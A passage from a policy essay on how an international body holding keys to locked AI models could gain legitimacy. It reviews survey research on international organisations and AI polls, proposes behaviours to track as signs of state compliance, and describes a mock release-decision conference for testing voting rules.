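A government might refuse majority voting because it expects voters to punish it for giving up control. Anderson, Bernauer and Kachi (2017) tested this in a survey experiment on climate policy, with 1,600 people in Germany and 1,600 in the United States. Some respondents read about international bodies that could decide by majority vote or whose decisions would take effect at home automatically. On average, these features did not significantly change how legitimate respondents thought the arrangements were. Respondents understood that their country would lose control, but they cared more about whether the procedure was good and whether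 the policy would work.

This does not justify dropping vetoes. Anderson and colleagues describe the shifts they tested as subtle, but a foreign majority locking a famous American company's model would be conspicuous. Also, no obvious rival benefits when a small climate rule goes wrong.

Dellmuth, Scholte and Tallberg (2019), in *Institutional sources of legitimacy for international organisations*, compared procedure with performance more directly. They surveyed about 5,700 people in Germany, the Philippines, South Africa and the United States about the UN Security Council, the IMF and the UN's climate convention. They considered democratic, technocratic and fair qualities of both procedure and performance. A procedure is democratic if affected people have a say, technocratic if decisions draw on expertise, and fair if the process is impartial.

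Both procedure and performance changed people's views, as did all three kinds of quality. The most qualities mattered for the IMF, fewer for the Security Council, and the fewest for the climate body. Stockholm University's *Can institutional reforms improve the legitimacy of international organizations* concludes that people's existing beliefs probably drive their attitudes to climate institutions. Existing beliefs could also drive attitudes to AI institutions if AI becomes a partisan issue.

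A body that holds AI model keys will find it difficult to show that it performs well, because its successes would be attacks that never happened, while disappointed developers could publicise every refusal. Most of the public's trust in it would therefore have to come from good procedure, at least until a serious incident.

Special rights for powerful states may reduce that trust. Dellmuth and colleagues cite Tana Johnson's finding that organisations are seen as less legitimate when they give major states a special say. *China's Leadership of IOs* (Arias and Hulvey, 2024) reports an experiment in Brazil and France in which Chinese leadership of the UN improved China's reputation but lowered the UN's legitimacy. American leadership also lowered it, which surprised the researchers. Appointing a director from neither frontier state looks like a precaution with few drawbacks.

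Nobody appears to have repeated any of these experiments exactly. In the closest follow-up, *Communication about Authority and Purpose*, Dellmuth and Tallberg (2023) tested how information about an organisation's authority and purpose affects people's views of it. Earlier experiments had mostly dealt with procedure and performance.

### Polls about AI

Polls on AI ask broader questions. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center asked people in 25 countries whether they trusted various governments to regulate AI effectively. A median of 53% trusted the European Union, 37% the United States and 27% China. Nine of the countries belong to the EU and the survey did not cover China, so these figures probably overstate the EU's lead. Still, people trusted the two governments that would hold vetoes, the United States and China, less than the EU.

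The University of Melbourne and the accounting firm KPMG surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries, including both frontier states, in late 2024 and early 2025. About 70% thought AI needed regulation, and roughly three quarters wanted international laws to be part of it. But people who support international laws may still not want a foreign board to lock their country's best model.

The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, polled 2,000 US adults in the autumn of 2025. It found that 64% thought developers should not build superhuman AI until it was proven safe and controllable, or should never build it. Only 5% favoured fast development with little regulation. The institute didn't specify in the question who would judge the proof.

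No published poll from 2025 or 2026 appears to cover how an international AI body should vote, who should have a veto or what should happen when members disagree. A pollster could usefully ask whether people would accept an international board's decision to keep their country's most advanced AI model locked if their own government had voted against it.

### How far to trust the answers

Survey respondents judge bodies that don't exist, usually after reading a few lines about them, and lose nothing if they choose badly. Someone who likes "binding decisions" in a questionnaire may feel differently when a decision closes a local employer. Volunteers for online panels may also follow politics more closely than the general public. In China and Russia, some people may hesitate to criticise their government's position even in an anonymous survey.

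Governments can also ignore public opinion. Americans in the 2019 survey disliked voluntary decisions, yet their government has since rejected global control of AI at the United Nations. The difference might be due to the wording of the survey, a change in opinion since 2019 or the fact that few Americans choose a president based on the candidate's views on the UN. Any of these would be a reason for drafters to be cautious about treating survey support as political support.

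Opinion can also change once politicians start arguing about a real institution. In 2021 Ghassim showed messages for and against the UN, the World Bank and the World Health Organization to more than 32,000 people in ten countries. Criticism from governments and protests by citizens had limited effects that varied by organisation. The organisations' own statements and reforms did not raise support by themselves, but they generally cancelled out the criticism. None of the ten countries was a frontier state, and a US president attacking a board over an American model would have a much larger audience. The body should at least have a spokesperson who can answer criticism the same day, including criticism of refusals whose details are secret.

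### Watching what governments do

Surveys could track public opinion once the authority opens, but for governments, behaviour is better evidence of acceptance. The informative cases are those in which a state complies with a decision that went against it, because complying with a decision it likes shows nothing about acceptance.

Locked chips make this harder to observe. If a model simply won't decrypt, its developer complies whether or not anyone thinks the board had the right to refuse. Observers would have to look at things the hardware can't force, such as whether a state sends its custodian, pays on time, and keeps buying chips with locks. Five kinds of behaviour are worth recording from the first day:

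- **Refusals to comply.** Mongolia belongs to the International Criminal Court but did not arrest Vladimir Putin when he visited in September 2024, despite the court's warrant. Mongolia depends on Russia for most of its fuel, so its refusal was weak evidence about the court. Refusals by states under no such pressure would be more worrying.
- **Withheld dues.** The United States stopped paying UNESCO in 2011, after its members admitted Palestine, because American law forbade the payments. It lost its vote in 2013, left, rejoined in 2023 and announced in 2025 that it would leave again. Late payment can also be an accounting problem, so the timing matters.
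- **Rival bodies.** China helped to found a development bank partly out of frustration with its IMF share, and its new AI cooperation organisation could become a rival to a key-holding body. Joining both is common and harmless. Members moving their models or money from one to the other would be a bad sign.
- **Challenges brought and accepted.** In 2014 the International Court of Justice ruled against Japan's whaling programme in the Antarctic. Japan ended that programme but started a revised one the next year, and it left the International Whaling Commission in 2019. It had obeyed the ruling and then stopped accepting the institution.
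- **Requests to join.** A poor country may apply because it wants access to models. A state with frontier developers that offered to put its best model under the locks would be giving something up, which is much better evidence.

A lack of complaints is ambiguous. The IAEA's unused arbitration clause, for example, doesn't show that states are content. A tribunal that hears a few cases a year, sometimes rules against a frontier state and loses no member states over its cases would be a better sign of acceptance than one with no cases.

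### Trying out a charter before anyone signs

Arms control negotiators have tested procedures before relying on them. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many governments held trial inspections at their own chemical plants while they were still negotiating the Chemical Weapons Convention. Britain also practised challenge inspections at its military sites, and used the experience to work out how inspectors could see enough to check compliance without seeing every secret. In 2014 the organisation preparing for the test-ban treaty ran a five-week mock inspection in Jordan, although the treaty wasn't in force.

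A founding conference could do the same with release decisions. It might work like this, with illustrative numbers:

1. Technical staff write files on twelve invented models, each with test results, an applicant and an objection from another state. Some should be routine, one should be an emergency, and a few should include evidence that only some delegates may see.
2. The conference picks 24 delegations: two from frontier states, six from other rich countries, six from large developing countries and ten from small states.
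3. Several groups of this kind decide the same cases under different rules, for example one state, one vote in one group and a double majority in another. Using separate groups prevents delegates from simply repeating their earlier answers.
4. Nine delegations in each group sit on the board and the others watch, as most states would. Seats rotate between cases.
5. Each delegation privately writes down what it wants before the vote. After the vote, it scores from 0 to 10 how likely its government would be to comply, and describes what the government would do instead.

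The scores that matter most come from delegations that didn't get what they wanted. Suppose these are the average scores from delegations on the losing side, weighted by the number of delegations of each type:

| Rule | Frontier states (2) | Other rich states (6) | Large developing states (6) | Small states (10) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One state, one vote | 3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 7.6 |
| Double majority | 7 | 7 | 6 | 6 | 6.3 |

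One state, one vote has the higher average score, but under it the body would probably lose the frontier states and their models. Choosing the rule with the highest minimum score would favour the double majority, whose lowest score is 6, compared with 3 for one state, one vote. The conference should look at both the average and the minimum, and at what the unhappy delegations said they would do, because a delegation that gives a score of 4 might protest and comply, or might move its next training run to chips without locks.

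Delegates will try to game the exercise. If the lowest score decides, a delegation can block a rule by always giving it zero. One way to expose this is to have delegations play another state in half of the cases, so that Kenya sometimes defends an American developer and the United States sometimes plays a state that gets ten days' notice of a release. If a delegation rates a rule 0 as itself and 8 in every other role, the others can discount the zero. Two frontier delegations are also too few for a reliable average, so each frontier state could send several teams, drawn from its legislature and laboratories as well as its foreign ministry.

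The conference could run surveys in member countries alongside the simulation, showing people a decision and its result instead of a list of institutional features. Xiaojun Li used a similar design in the United States, varying the nationality of the International Court of Justice judge who cast the deciding vote against the United States. A survey on model keys could vary whether the deciding vote came from China, Britain or Brazil, and whether the respondent's own country won or lost.

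A simulation can't reproduce the pressure of a real decision worth hundreds of billions of dollars, and officials who comply in a conference room may receive different instructions from home. It is therefore better at finding faults in a charter than at proving that the charter will work. If frontier delegations walk out over an invented model, they will almost certainly walk out over a real one. The organisers should agree in advance which results would make them rewrite a rule, for instance any type of state whose losing delegations average below 5. They should also give governments the same questionnaire after the board's first real refusals and compare the answers with what those governments then do.
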